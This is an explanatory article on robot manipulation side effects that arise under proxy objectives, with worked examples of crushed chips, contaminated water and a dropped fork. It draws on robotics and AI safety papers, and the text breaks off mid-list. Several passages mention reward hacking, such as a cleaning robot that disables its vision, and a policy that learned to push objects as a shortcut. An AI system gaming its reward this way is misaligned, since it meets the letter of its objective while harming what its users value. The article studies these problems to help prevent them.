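# Side effects in robot manipulation under a proxy objective: crushed chips, contaminated water and dropped forks

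## What did the robot do wrong with the chips, the water and the fork?

In robot manipulation, a side effect is harm that results from how a robot does a task and that its training objective does not count. For example, a robot arm might lift a bag of potato chips successfully but crush the chips in its grip. Side effects are one case of a general problem in artificial intelligence. People can seldom write down everything they want from a machine, so engineers train it on an objective that is easier to specify, and behaviour that does well on that objective can still be unwanted.

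Tian, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback*, studied three such tasks on a Franka arm, a common research robot with a gripper at its end. The arm had to pick up a bag of chips, pick up a cup of water, and put a fork into a bowl. The person it worked for, whom the researchers call the end-user, also had a preference about how the arm should do each task. A preference is implicit if the user holds it but has not stated it in the instruction. The table lists each preference and what happened. The "base policy" is the program that controlled the arm at the start, before anyone corrected it for the user's preferences.

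| Stated goal | Implicit preference | What the base policy did | Harm | Preferred behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the bag of chips | Keep the chips whole | Squeezed the middle of the bag | Crushed chips | Hold the bag by its edge |
| Pick up the cup | Keep the gripper away from the water | Gripped the cup with part of the gripper inside it | Contaminated water | Lift the cup by its handle |
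| Pick up the fork and place it in the bowl | Keep the tines clean and set the fork down softly | Touched the tines and dropped the fork outside the bowl | Unhygienic tines, a hard fall, a fork in the wrong place | Hold the handle and release the fork gently into the bowl |

The evidence is stronger for some of these harms than for others. Tian and colleagues write that the arm crushed the chips, although their description of the user's preference says only that squeezing the middle of the bag may crush them. With the cup, they report that the gripper touched the inside. The user objected because of contamination, but how bad it was would depend on what the gripper had touched before. The user disapproved of most of the base policy's test runs in all three tasks.

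### How the arm had learned the tasks

The base policy is a visuomotor policy, a learned program that turns camera images into robot motions. Tian and colleagues used a Diffusion Policy, a neural network that starts from random numbers and refines them step by step into a plausible sequence of movements. It took in the current and previous images from a wrist camera and a second camera with a view of the scene. It had no language input, so a user could not have told it to be careful with the chips. It learned even the stated goal only from recordings, with a separate set for each task.

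Teleoperators made those recordings by steering the arm remotely while a computer stored the images and movements. Tian and colleagues collected 100 demonstrations per task this way. Imitation learning then adjusted the policy until it produced similar motions.

The demonstrations showed different ways, called modes, of doing the same task. *From Foresight to Forethought* (Wu, Tian and colleagues, 2025) gives the counts for a companion experiment with the same three tasks. In 50 of the 100 cup demonstrations, the gripper holds the cup by the rim and touches the inner surface, and in the other 50 it holds the handle. For the chips, 50 demonstrations show a grip on the middle of the bag and 50 a grip on the top edge. The fork demonstrations vary both the grip (tines or handle) and the height of release (high or low), which gives four modes with 25 demonstrations each. The user in the table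 wanted only the mode with a handle grip and a low release.

A rollout is one recorded or simulated execution of a policy from start to finish. For each test rollout, Tian and colleagues set up the task in a new random configuration. The computer drew 100 motion plans from the policy and grouped them into four modes, and the arm carried out the most likely one. The user then graded the behaviour as good or bad.

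Nowhere in the training of the base policy was there a reward. A reward, in machine learning, is a number that scores behaviour, and a program that learns from rewards changes itself so as to collect more of them. The true reward is the score that would reflect everything the user cares about. The robot does not have it, and for a bag of chips it would be hard for anyone to write down. In a simple simulation it is easy enough. Tian and colleagues did it for a simulated robot that pushes an object to a goal while the user wants the robot and the object to stay out of a forbidden zone. In slightly simplified notation, the user's true reward at each moment is

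reward = −(distance from object to goal) − 2 × V

where V equals 1 if the object is closer to the forbidden zone than a set safety distance, and 0 if it is not. Progress towards the goal raises the score, and every moment too near the zone costs two points. Now delete the last term. What remains is a score for progress alone, and a robot that learned from it could push the object straight through the zone and lose nothing.

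The shortened score is a proxy objective, meaning something a robot trains on in place of the true reward. Because it is a score, it is also a proxy reward. The base policy's proxy objective was imitation. Tian and colleagues call imitation a proxy because copying people is a convenient training goal that stands in for the real one, the reward inside the person's head. When the arm crushed the chips, it was producing motions like those people had shown it, not cutting corners to earn points for lifting the bag. In a comment posted alongside *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback*, the researchers also attribute the fork errors to imitation. They explain that the policy imitates diverse teleoperators and "thus" frequently touches the tines and drops the fork out of the bowl.

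### The vase and the bag of chips

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives a standard formulation of a negative side effect. A designer specifies an objective that focuses on a specific task and leaves out other aspects of the environment. This in effect treats those aspects as unimportant, although changing some of them may do harm.

Amodei and colleagues give the example of a robot whose job is to move a box across a room, with a vase of water in its path. If the robot receives reward only for moving the box, and the quickest way leads through the vase, it will probably knock the vase over. They write that the designer should have asked for something closer to "perform task X subject to common-sense constraints on the environment".

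The chips fit this description well. Picking up the bag is task X, and leaving the chips whole is the kind of constraint that people take for granted and so never mention. Likewise, the arm picks up the cup as it should, but the objective left out the state of the water.

The comparison with the box-moving robot is imperfect. That robot hits the vase because the direct route earns more reward, whereas the arm had nothing to gain from squeezing the bag in the middle, since imitation gives no credit for speed or ease. But in both cases, the objective doesn't penalize the damage. If the demonstrations include squeezes as well as edge grips, faithfully copying a squeeze satisfies the imitation objective just as well as copying an edge grip, even if the chips break.

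Amodei and colleagues distinguish side effects from reward hacking, where a system technically satisfies its objective through a trick that defeats the purpose. For instance, a cleaning robot rewarded for detecting no mess might disable its own vision. The robot used no such trick with the chips or the cup, and the bag was actually in the air.

Recent robotics benchmarks include cases similar to the vase. In one from *SafeStage* (2026), a benchmark for robots that follow instructions in ordinary language, the robot has to bring a can to a plate. It goes directly for the can and knocks over a bottle. A conventional checker records a success because the can is on the plate. *SafeStage* calls this "unsafe success", a term that would also suit the crushed chips. Another benchmark, *RoboInF* (2026), gives each policy one score for finishing the task and a joint score that also requires the robot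 to respect the conditions on how to do it. For two current policies, evaluated on 861 episodes under each of two visual conditions, a substantial gap between the task and joint scores remained even after further training on the benchmark's demonstrations.

Guan, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Task Success is not Enough*, give the distinction a compact mathematical form. Let G be the set of all situations in which the robot has fulfilled the instruction, and let G⁺ be the part of G that also satisfies common human preferences. Then

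G⁻ = G ∖ G⁺

is what is left over: the situations in which the robot has reached the goal and a person would still object. A lifted bag of crumbs belongs to G⁻. So does a lifted cup of water that has had a gripper in it, though here the description of the situation has to include some history, because the cup may look just the same afterwards. Guan and colleagues allow for that in their definition of a state.

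Their own examples come from similar household work. A robot hands someone a pair of scissors point first, squashes a piece of bread, or forces a cabinet door in a way that may damage the hinge without any visible sign at the time. They built a collection of 175 videos around mishaps like these, covering 51 tasks and drawn from public robot videos, existing demonstration data and their own trials of robot policies. People re-enacted most of the mishaps with a hand-held grabber for safety and convenience, so the collection doesn't show how often real robots behave this way. It does suggest that mishaps like the crushed chips aren't limited to one laboratory.

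### What went wrong with the fork

Tian and colleagues introduce their examples by writing that the base policy completed the tasks while behaving in undesired ways. This cannot be quite right for the fork. The task was to put the fork in the bowl, and in their example it ended up outside the bowl. In the notation above, that run is not in G⁻ because it is not in G.

The fork example combines three faults. Touching the tines is unhygienic, and it would be a side effect even if the fork landed perfectly, because somebody would be about to eat with it. Missing the bowl is a failure of the task itself, which explains the user's dislike without any theory of side effects. Releasing the fork from too high could be either kind of fault. If the fork lands in the bowl with a clatter, the arm has reached the goal but handled the fork roughly. If the fork falls outside, the height of the release is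 a likely cause of the failure.

Wu and colleagues similarly distinguish two ways such policies go wrong. A robot can fail completely, as when it knocks over a cup while trying to grasp it, or behave inappropriately, as when it serves a guest a cup of water with its gripper inside the cup. Missing the bowl is a complete failure, while touching the fork's tines is inappropriate behavior.

The boundary depends somewhat on the definition used. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) defines negative side effects as undesired effects of an agent's actions that occur in addition to the intended ones, and its definition includes some that can prevent the agent from finishing its task. The hard fall could therefore count as a side effect that also spoils the placement. But the missed bowl is hard to describe as a side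 effect, because it is the absence of the intended effect.

The two faults need different kinds of checking. Saisubramanian and colleagues note that side effects that block the task are relatively easy to identify, while those that don't are typically difficult to foresee when designing the system. A checker that looks for a fork in the bowl would catch every miss, but it would not detect the robot's hand on the tines. In the experiment by Tian and colleagues, the user's grade covers both the result and how the robot achieved it, but the grade is only good or bad, so it does not record which fault led to a bad grade.

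### Harm or taste?

A result is harmful only if it goes against somebody's interests. Amodei and colleagues likewise note that there is no need to avoid a side effect that everyone likes. So it is fair to ask how many people would share the objections of the user in this experiment.

Nearly everyone would object to the crushed chips. A person who asks for a bag of chips wants them whole, and the damage is permanent, as it is with the vase. At most, the instruction about the edge of the bag is specific to this user, and even that is a means to an end. If the gripper were soft enough to hold the middle without breaking anything, the user would have little to complain about. The robot could also have lifted the bag without crushing the chips, at least in the setting that Wu and colleagues describe, where half of the demonstrations showed a grip on the edge that left them whole.

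The water is a slightly different case, because putting fingers in it would harm nobody if the cup were on its way to the sink. But Wu and colleagues have the robot serve a guest, and most people would object to a machine's fingers in a drink they are about to be given. The damage is also easier to undo than broken chips, since anyone who notices can pour the water away and refill the cup. Touching the tines is objectionable for the same reason, because it breaks a widely shared rule of hygiene for a fork that someone is going to eat with.

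The preference for releasing the fork gently comes closest to pure taste. As long as the fork lands in the bowl, one user may dislike the noise or worry about the bowl while another does not care. Amodei and colleagues' term "common-sense constraints" would cover the broken chips and probably the guest's water, but it would not easily cover the height from which a fork should fall.

The definition by Saisubramanian and colleagues is broader because it depends on what is undesired. They list violating user preferences as a main source of negative side effects, and add that individual and cultural differences make these preferences hard to encode. By that standard, a loud drop into the bowl is a negative side effect only if the user minds it. The circumstances can matter too. Wu and colleagues also tested a cup with oil on its handle, and in that case they wanted the robot to grip the rim instead.

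## Why does a policy that completes the task crush the chips?

Tian and colleagues trained their base policy only to imitate people. Two other proxy objectives are also common. One is task success, where a computer checks at the end whether the robot did the job and rewards it if so. The other is visible progress, where the reward rises as the camera image comes to resemble a picture of the finished job. All three objectives can lead to crushed chips, but for different reasons.

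### Imitation

Imitation learning adjusts a policy so that the demonstrated motions become as probable as possible. To see what this does to a habit, take some invented numbers: out of 100 demonstrations, 60 grip the bag in the middle and 40 grip it by the edge. If the policy chooses the middle grip with probability p, the logarithm of the probability that it gives to all 100 choices is

60 log p + 40 log(1 − p)

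This sum is largest where 60/p = 40/(1 − p), which gives p = 0.6, so the best imitator squeezes the bag as often as the teleoperators did. A policy that never squeezed would be a worse imitator, because it would assign zero probability to 60 of the 100 recordings. A Diffusion Policy doesn't compute this sum directly, but learning to turn random numbers into the recorded motions pushes it towards the same mixture.

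In the tests, the policy sampled 100 plans from that mixture, and the arm always carried out the most likely mode among them. If there are only two modes and the policy favours the middle grip 60% of the time, the middle grip will make up the majority of 100 independent draws in about 97% of cases, so the arm will almost always use it.

The effect on the chips can be large. Suppose the middle grip crushes them half the time and the edge grip 5% of the time (these figures are also invented). A robot that picked one plan at random would crush the chips in 32% of its attempts, and one that follows the majority would crush them in about 49%. If 60 of the demonstrations had shown the edge grip, following the majority would reduce the crushing instead, because it makes the robot use the more common grip even more often.

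The real results only partly fit this account. The user approved of 6 of the base policy's 15 test runs with the chips (40%). If one grip had been in the majority everywhere, approval should have been close to 0% or 100%, unless the robot often made other mistakes. The most likely grip probably changed with the position of the bag and the arm, which Tian and colleagues varied from test to test.

The user approved of only 3 of the 15 cup runs. In the companion experiment by Wu and colleagues, half of the cup demonstrations showed the handle grip. If the demonstrations here were split the same way and each run were a fair coin toss, a result this low would occur only about 2% of the time. Under the majority rule, the policy may have regularly chosen the rim because slightly more demonstrations showed that grip. This is a guess, since Tian and colleagues don't report how many of their demonstrations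 showed each grip, and a bad grade could also reflect some other fault.

### Task success

After a policy has learned by imitation, engineers often train it further with reinforcement learning, letting it practise and rewarding it for good results. The simplest reward is 1 if the robot completes the task and 0 if it does not. According to *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* (2026), many recent works on reinforcement learning for robots rely only on sparse rewards like this, given at the end and based on the outcome.

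A system by Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *SimpleVLA-RL*, shows how such a reward reaches the individual movements. They trained a vision-language-action model, a policy that receives an instruction in words as well as camera images. The model attempts the same task several times from the same starting point. Each attempt earns a 1 or a 0, and the computer then compares it with the rest of its group:

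advantage = (reward of this attempt − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. It gives every movement in an attempt the same credit.

If six of eight attempts to lift the bag succeed, the average reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success has an advantage of about +0.58 and each failure about −1.73. If three of the six successful lifts crushed the chips, those three still receive +0.58. Training therefore reinforces the squeeze along with the arm's other actions in those lifts.

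Li and colleagues also leave out any group of attempts that all succeed or all fail, because their advantages would be zero. This is sensible for learning the task, but once the arm lifts the bag every time, training no longer changes how it does so, even if it crushes the chips.

Every successful lift earns the same reward, but the two grips may not succeed equally often. If the middle grip slips less often, it earns more total reward over many attempts. How the policy grasps then depends on which grip is more likely to succeed.

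Success criteria used in practice can be met despite such side effects. *Support-Constrained RL Enables Real-World Policy Improvement without Real-World Experience* (2026) counts a cup grasp as successful when the cup is at least 0.20 metres high, so a grasp with a robot finger in the water would still count. The paper also applies small penalties for fast joint movements and sudden changes of action, which may discourage rough handling but don't depend on where the fingers are.

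*Support2Sim* (2026) uses two rewards for the same tasks. Its dense reward gives credit for each stage of the work and subtracts points for disturbing objects, moving abruptly and releasing an object from a height. Its sparse reward is 1 for success at the final step and 0 otherwise, with no penalties. Under the sparse reward, a policy would get the same score for dropping a fork into the bowl from a height as for setting it down gently.

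There are good practical reasons to use the simpler reward. *AlphaNIST* (2026) compares a success-only reward with a more detailed one for robots that assemble parts. When the number of parallel training environments increased from 1,000 to 4,000, the success rate rose from 38.6% to 78.9% with the success-only reward but stayed at about 12% with the detailed one. With 256,000 environments and the same method of choosing starting positions, the success-only reward still did better, reaching 97.4% compared with 77.4%. Li and colleagues add that a success reward carries over easily from one task to another, whereas rewards for intermediate steps often have to be redesigned. So a reward that ignores how the robot acts may also produce the most capable robot.

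### Visible progress

A progress reward provides guidance during the task as well as at the end. In the version that Tian, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *What Matters to You?*, used for comparison, a neural network turns each camera image into a list of numbers, called a representation. The reward at time t is

reward = −‖φ(image at time t) − φ(goal image)‖

where φ is the network and the bars measure the distance between the two lists. The reward rises to zero as the scene approaches the one in the goal image.

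The network had learned from 500 demonstrations to match corresponding moments in different recordings of the same task. This is a good way to learn how far along a task is, but Tian and colleagues point out that it can miss other things that mattered to the people in the recordings, such as a region they avoided.

The table compares two possible paths for the earlier task of pushing an object to a goal past a forbidden zone. The numbers are again invented. For simplicity, the progress score uses the physical distance to the goal instead of the distance between images. The true reward uses the earlier formula, with its two-point penalty.

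| Path | Distance to goal at each moment | Moments too near the zone | Total progress score | Total true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through the zone | 4, 3, 2, 1, 0 | 2 | −10 | −14 |
| Around the zone | 4, 3.5, 3, 2, 1, 0 | 0 | −13.5 | −13.5 |

The user would prefer the path around the zone, but the path through it gets a higher progress score. Both paths earn the same at any given distance from the goal, but the detour scores lower because it keeps the object far from the goal for longer. Tian and colleagues also found, in their simulated version of this task, that a progress reward gave high scores to paths that broke the user's rule.

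Careful handling often takes longer, so the same thing could happen with the fork, which takes more time to lower into the bowl than to drop from above. If the goal image for the chips shows the gripper at the edge of the bag, a robot that holds the middle will end up with a slightly different image and perhaps a lower reward. But no camera can see the broken chips inside the closed bag.

*Position: Good Embodied Reward Models Need Bad Behavior Data* (2026) describes similar problems in more complex tasks. A robot may appear to make progress while placing objects in unstable positions, making unsafe contact with its surroundings or taking shortcuts. In one video, the task seems to be going well until the robot drops a wiper. The model scoring the video lowered its score sharply at the drop only after the researchers gave it an example of a failure labeled with low rewards.

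### How far does training shift the robot's habits?

Reinforcement learning usually starts from a base policy that can already do the task some of the time. Engineers often add a penalty for moving away from that policy, so that the robot doesn't lose what it has learned. *SimpleVLA-RL* (Li, Zuo and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard form of this penalty as a weight β (beta) multiplied by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

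For a robot that chooses among several modes, let q be the old probability of a mode, p its new probability and r its expected reward. Training then looks for the values of p that maximise

Σ p r − β Σ p log(p / q)

where the sums run over all the modes and the probabilities add up to 1. At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one mode to another must bring no gain. This requires r − β log(p / q) to be the same for every mode, and rearranging gives

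new probability ∝ old probability × exp(expected reward / β)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", so one calculates the right-hand side for each mode and divides each result by their total. As β decreases, the robot's choice of mode depends more on the reward and less on its earlier behavior.

Now apply this to the bag of chips, with task success as the only reward. All the numbers are invented:

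| Grip | Old probability | Chance of success | Chance of crushing the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge | 40% | 80% | 5% |
| Middle | 60% | 95% | 50% |

With β = 0.25, the calculation is

edge: 0.4 × exp(0.80 / 0.25) ≈ 9.8

middle: 0.6 × exp(0.95 / 0.25) ≈ 26.8

The new probability of the edge grip is 9.8 / (9.8 + 26.8), or about 27%, down from 40%. The calculation does not include the chance of crushing, so the result would still be 27% if the middle grip crushed the chips every time.

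The next table shows the same calculation for other values of β. The last column is based on the assumption that crushing is equally common in successful and failed lifts.

| β | Edge grip | Successful lifts | Crushed chips | Successful lifts with whole chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 40% | 89% | 32% | 59% |
| 1 | 36% | 90% | 34% | 58% |
| 0.25 | 27% | 91% | 38% | 55% |
| 0.1 | 13% | 93% | 44% | 51% |
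| 0.05 | 3% | 95% | 49% | 48% |

As β falls, the robot completes its task more often but serves the user less well. An engineer who looked only at the column of successful lifts would see steady improvement. The figures assume that the robot samples its grip from these probabilities. A robot that always used its most likely grip would already have been squeezing the bag nearly every time, so the extra training would make little visible difference.

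Good demonstrations offer limited protection. If the teleoperators had been careful and the base policy used the edge grip 95% of the time, training on success alone would cut that to about 49%, with the same success rates and β = 0.05. The same training method would raise the edge grip from 40% to about 68%, with β = 0.25, if the reward counted only lifts that left the chips whole.

The formula simplifies the problem by treating the grip as a single choice with fixed rates of success and crushing, while a real policy can also get better at each grip. It also describes the best possible policy under the given reward, and practical training may stop well short of that.

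### Have real policies changed their manner of acting?

Li and colleagues report a clear example of such a change in a simulated task where the robot had to move a can to a pot. In every demonstration, the robot grasped the can, carried it over and put it down. After reinforcement learning with the success reward, the policy pushed the can to the pot instead. Something similar happened when the robot had to place one object beside another. Li and colleagues call this behaviour "pushcut", short for "push-driven shortcut".

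Li and colleagues explain that the policy can switch to whatever works because, as the formula suggests, pushing and grasping earn the same reward when they complete the task. In the can task, the overall success rate rose from 28.1% to 61.2%, though they don't say how much of this gain came from pushing.

The researchers had also removed the usual penalty for departing from the base policy by setting β to zero. The penalty might have kept the robot grasping the can, but they removed it partly to save memory and time and partly because it might prevent the policy from exploring new behaviours. They encouraged exploration further by making the policy's choices more random during practice.

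The formula multiplies old probabilities, so a probability of zero stays zero. Pushing was absent from the demonstrations, but the base policy must at least occasionally have produced movements close to it. Training can quickly make a rare behaviour common. If a policy pushes 1% of the time, and pushing succeeds in 90% of attempts while grasping succeeds in 30%, then training with β = 0.1 would raise the share of pushing to about 80%. These numbers are invented, but Li and colleagues also found that results depended on the base policy, with reinforcement learning failing completely when that policy never succeeded and helping very little when it succeeded less than 5% of the time.

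Pushing may or may not count as a side effect. Li and colleagues present it as a more efficient solution, and they may well be right for a sealed can on a bare table. But an open can could spill, and a delicate surface could get scratched. They do not report any damage or how often the policy pushed, and their examples come from simulation. They do show that training on success alone can replace a way of acting that all the demonstrations shared. If the demonstrators had grasped the object for a reason, the robot would also have lost the benefit of grasping it.

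*AlphaNIST* describes new behaviors that emerged without demonstrations. Its policy learned to tap and pivot parts into place, and to release a part and pick it up again when the first grip was unsuitable. To screw on a nut, it tapped one side repeatedly until the thread advanced. The reward did not specify any of these movements. They seem useful for assembly, and there is no report that they harmed the parts, but a scratch on the nut would not change a reward of this kind either.

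In neither case did a robot learn to break things because breaking them led to more success. The evidence supports the chips example's claim that training on success changes how the robot acts, but the claim that this change makes the damage worse is still based on the invented numbers.

### Do omitted attributes always get sacrificed?

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) argue more generally that optimizing a proxy causes side effects, at least under certain conditions. They imagine a world with several attributes that a person values. The person's utility, a measure of how good the world is for them, rises with each attribute. Resources are limited, so the world cannot have more of everything. A robot receives a proxy that includes only some of the attributes, and it keeps changing the world to score higher on that proxy.

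They first prove that if this process settles at a final state, every omitted attribute will be at its minimum. Suppose an omitted attribute is still above its minimum. The robot could lower it a little without reducing the proxy score, and use the freed resources to raise an attribute the proxy includes. This would raise the proxy score, so the state could not have been final.

This result alone does not show that the person is worse off. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that the final state "may not even be suboptimal", since the gains could outweigh the losses. Their second theorem gives conditions under which the losses must eventually outweigh the gains. Roughly, changing the world too far in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. Under those conditions, the person's utility eventually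 drops below any given level.

The paper's example is a system that recommends content online. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but the proxy includes only the first two. At first, optimising the proxy benefits the designers overall. Then the benefit levels off and turns into a loss, because the system keeps reducing diversity and well-being for small gains in revenue and engagement quality. The same happens whichever two attributes the proxy includes.

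Some of these assumptions fit the bag of chips. A reward for lifting the bag omits the condition of the chips, and the user prefers them whole. The assumption about limited resources is less certain. In the theorem, giving up an omitted attribute always allows more of something the reward includes. For the chips, this would require squeezing to make the lift more reliable. It does in the invented example, but Tian and colleagues don't report separate success rates for the two grips. If squeezing didn't make the lift more reliable, optimising for success would not favour it.

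The theorem also assumes that the robot optimises its proxy as far as it can, but the base policy only learned to match the demonstrations. Even a policy later trained on success would stop optimising early if β were large. The conclusion about unlimited losses does not apply to a single bag of chips either, because the damage is complete once the chips are crumbs.

The argument therefore explains the laboratory result poorly, because nothing there was optimising for success. It is better as a warning about trying to improve the arm by rewarding successful lifts. If squeezing really is more reliable, more training with that reward would make the problem worse.

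Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also describe two solutions. The first is for the robot to leave all the omitted attributes as they were at the start, so that any gain on a suitably chosen proxy is a real gain for the person. This would work for the chips, which are whole when the robot arrives, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge how hard it is to avoid affecting a large and unknown set of attributes. The second is for the person to keep watching the robot and changing the proxy as needed. This helps only if the robot changes the world slowly enough for the person to react, and if it reduces the omitted attributes no more than the gain on the proxy requires.

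A proxy can also fail by rewarding something it should leave out, which is the case *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses. Even a small reward for an intermediate step may make it optimal to stay at that step and never reach the goal. For instance, a robot that earned points for every moment it held the fork might score higher by holding on to it than by putting it in the bowl. That robot would fail at its task, whereas the robot that crushes the chips completes its task.

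### When is the proxy harmless?

A proxy does no harm if it favours the behaviour the user wants. For imitation, this means most demonstrations should show the preferred mode in the situations where the robot will work. For visible progress, the preferred path should also be the quickest. For task success, the preferred mode should be the most reliable.

The last case occurs if the two success rates in the example are swapped, so that the edge grip succeeds 95% of the time and the middle grip 80%. With β = 0.25, training on success raises the use of the edge grip from 40% to about 55% of attempts, and the share of attempts that crush chips falls from 32% to about 25%. With β = 0.05, the robot uses the edge grip in about 93% of attempts. The reward still takes no account of the chips, but fewer are crushed because the grip that succeeds more often also crushes them less often.

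If both grips are equally reliable, the formula leaves their probabilities unchanged. Training on success would then neither cause nor fix the crushing, and the robot would keep gripping as it learned to from the demonstrations. A user therefore can't infer much about the chips from a high success rate, because the arm could reach that rate with either grip.

In a single task, a success reward can discourage one unwanted behavior but not another. Dropping the fork from high above the bowl may well cause more misses than releasing it from lower down. A reward for getting the fork into the bowl would then discourage high drops, but only because of the misses, not because of the noise or the hard landing. If holding the fork by its tines is as secure as holding it by the handle, the same reward would not discourage that grip.

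## Can the designer write penalties for side effects in advance?

A designer who expects the robot to crush the chips can subtract points for it:

reward = success − λ × crushing

Success and crushing are each 1 or 0, and the weight λ (lambda) is the number of successful lifts that one crushed bag cancels out. With λ = 1, a successful lift that crushes the chips has a reward of 0.

With the invented rates of success and crushing from the earlier example, the expected rewards for the two grips are

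edge: 0.80 − 0.05λ

middle: 0.95 − 0.50λ

The edge grip earns more reward than the squeeze only when λ is greater than 1/3. With λ = 0.2, the designer penalizes the right harm, but training still makes the squeeze more common because the reward for the extra successful lifts exceeds the penalty for the extra breakage.

The next table applies the earlier reweighting formula, with β = 0.25 and a base policy that uses the edge grip 40% of the time.

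| λ | Edge grip | Successful lifts | Crushed chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27% | 91% | 38% |
| 1/3 | 40% | 89% | 32% |
| 1 | 69% | 85% | 19% |
| 3 | 99% | 80% | 6% |

The edge grip produces 16 successful lifts for every crushed bag. At λ = 16, the penalty for one crushed bag cancels the reward for those lifts, so the grip's expected reward is zero, the same as for leaving the bag alone. Above 16, even careful attempts lose points on average, so the robot does best by not touching the bag.

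A penalty for departing from the base policy weakens this effect. Suppose the base policy uses the edge grip 40% of the time, uses the middle grip 59% of the time and leaves the bag alone 1% of the time. With β = 0.25, the trained robot would still try to lift the bag in 95% of cases at λ = 20, but in only 4% at λ = 50.

The wide range from 1/3 to 16 depends on how gentle the edge grip is. If it crushed the chips 30% of the time, λ would have to lie between 0.75 and about 2.7. Someone who writes the penalty before the robot has handled any chips doesn't know these rates.

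The effect of a penalty also changes during training. Suppose a robot gets a reward of 1 for lifting the bag and a penalty of λ = 1 for crushing the chips. If it lifts the bag in 10% of its early attempts and crushes the chips in 50%, its expected reward is −0.4 per attempt. It can score 0 by staying away from the bag, but then it never practises the gentle grip that would make lifting worthwhile.

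*Trajectory First* (Braun, Auddy and Toussaint, 2025) reports this kind of avoidance in simulation. A robot arm had to press a button on a box. The reward was based on how far the button went down, minus a penalty for hitting the rest of the box. Harder contact brought a larger penalty. When the researchers sharply raised the collision penalty, an existing training method called Domino produced policies that did not touch the box at all and ended with scores close to zero.

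Braun and colleagues' own method worked better. It searches for complete movements that press the button, then trains the policies with those movements as examples. All of its policies still solved the task under the higher penalty, though with lower scores than before. This suggests that the arm with the chips would be less likely to get stuck, since its base policy already lifts the bag. But the experiment doesn't show when the penalty becomes too high, because Braun and colleagues don't report the raised weight.

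Every penalty also needs a measurable quantity. A collision penalty is easy to compute because a simulator can calculate the force of the collision. For the chips, a designer could penalise grip force above some limit, and for the water, any part of the gripper inside the cup. For the fork, the designer would need two more rules, one for contact with the tines and one for the height of release. If a user also disliked the robot tilting the cup, the designer would have to add another rule.

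### Limits on cost

Instead of choosing λ, the designer can decide how much harm is acceptable:

maximise expected success, subject to expected crushing ≤ d

Researchers call the number d the budget, and they call a task with such limits a constrained Markov decision process. Most people would find it easier to say how often the robot may crush the chips than how many lifts a bag of chips is worth. Each kind of harm can have its own cost and budget, as the survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) explains, so the water and the fork could have separate limits.

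The usual way to train under a limit still involves λ, but the computer adjusts it:

new λ = old λ + step size × (average cost − d)

with λ never allowed below zero. When the robot does too much damage, the penalty grows, and when it stays within budget, the penalty shrinks.

Suppose the user accepts crushed chips in 10% of attempts. The robot then has to use the edge grip in at least 89% of attempts, and it lifts the bag about 82% of the time. With β = 0.25, λ would settle at about 1.7. The robot would still squeeze the bag in the other 11% of attempts, because the limit applies to the average. Neither grip could meet a limit of 4%, so the robot would have to leave the bag alone at least one time in five.

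*SafeVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied cost limits to a vision-language-action model that moved through simulated homes, looked for objects and picked them up. The paper defined five kinds of hazard. One, "fragile collections", covers damage to fragile items near the object the robot is handling. Another covers the robot causing a precariously placed object to fall, such as a knife at the edge of a surface. Each violation added 1 to the cost.

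They compared the result with FLaRe, an earlier method that uses reinforcement learning without explicit safety limits. In the picking-up task, the average cost fell from 7.08 to 0.37, while the success rate rose from 91.2% to 92.8%. Across all three types of task, the cost was 83.58% lower. So a robot can become much less destructive without completing fewer tasks, at least in simulation and for the hazards the designers listed. Crushing the requested bag wouldn't count as damage to a fragile collection, because that category covers the items around the bag.

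The adjustable weight also needs a reasonable starting value. *SafeDojo* (2026) trains a similar model inside a network that predicts video of the results of the robot's actions, so collisions during practice break nothing. In one of its simulated tasks, the robot succeeded without a collision 58% of the time when the weight started at 0.2, compared with 38% when it started at 0.1 and 26% when it started at 0.6. Training lasted only 20 to 100 updates, which left little time to correct a bad starting value.

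*SafeDojo* reached an average safe success rate of 53.25% on the first level of a benchmark, where obstacles stood close to the target, compared with 45.00% for the SafeVLA method. On the second level, where the obstacles were farther from the target but in the robot's path, the two were almost equal, at 49.62% and 49.50%. In a few trials on a real Franka arm, *SafeDojo*'s rate was 70% across five tasks.

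*SafeDojo* learns its cost from labels that record only whether a collision happened, and the paper acknowledges that these miss finer risks such as contact force. That gap would be serious for the chips, because the gripper has to touch the bag to lift it, and whether the chips are crushed depends on where and how hard it presses.

Tayal and Nambi (2026), in *ShieldVLA*, object to limits on average cost because they allow occasional violations that may be critical. Their alternative assigns each situation a safety margin, which is positive while the robot is safe and negative during a violation. Leaving out a discount for later events, the safety value of a situation is

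safety value = the best, over all policies, of the lowest margin that would ever occur

Crushing the chips even briefly makes the lowest margin negative, however carefully the robot behaves before and after. If a learned estimate of the lowest margin indicates that the robot can still stay safe, training uses only the task reward. Otherwise, training drops the task reward and pushes the robot towards safer actions.

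Tayal and Nambi report that their method had a 57% lower safety cost than SafeVLA and a success rate 0.13 higher, averaged over five test environments. Their method doesn't guarantee safety either, because the estimate can be wrong. For the chips, it would also need a margin that shrinks as the grip approaches the breaking point, and somebody would have to define or label that margin.

### Rewards written from a user's comments

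The designer may not know what the user will object to, but the user can often say so after watching the robot. Srivastava, Wang and colleagues, in *ROSETTA*, turn such comments into reward code. The user writes in ordinary language, and language models do the programming in three stages:

1. Preference grounding works out what the comment refers to. The model receives images of the robot's last attempt and the earlier comments, so that it can interpret a request such as "get it to the center".
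2. Staging divides the requested behaviour into steps that the robot can earn rewards for.
3. Coding writes the reward function, checks it against a list of common mistakes and produces several variants.

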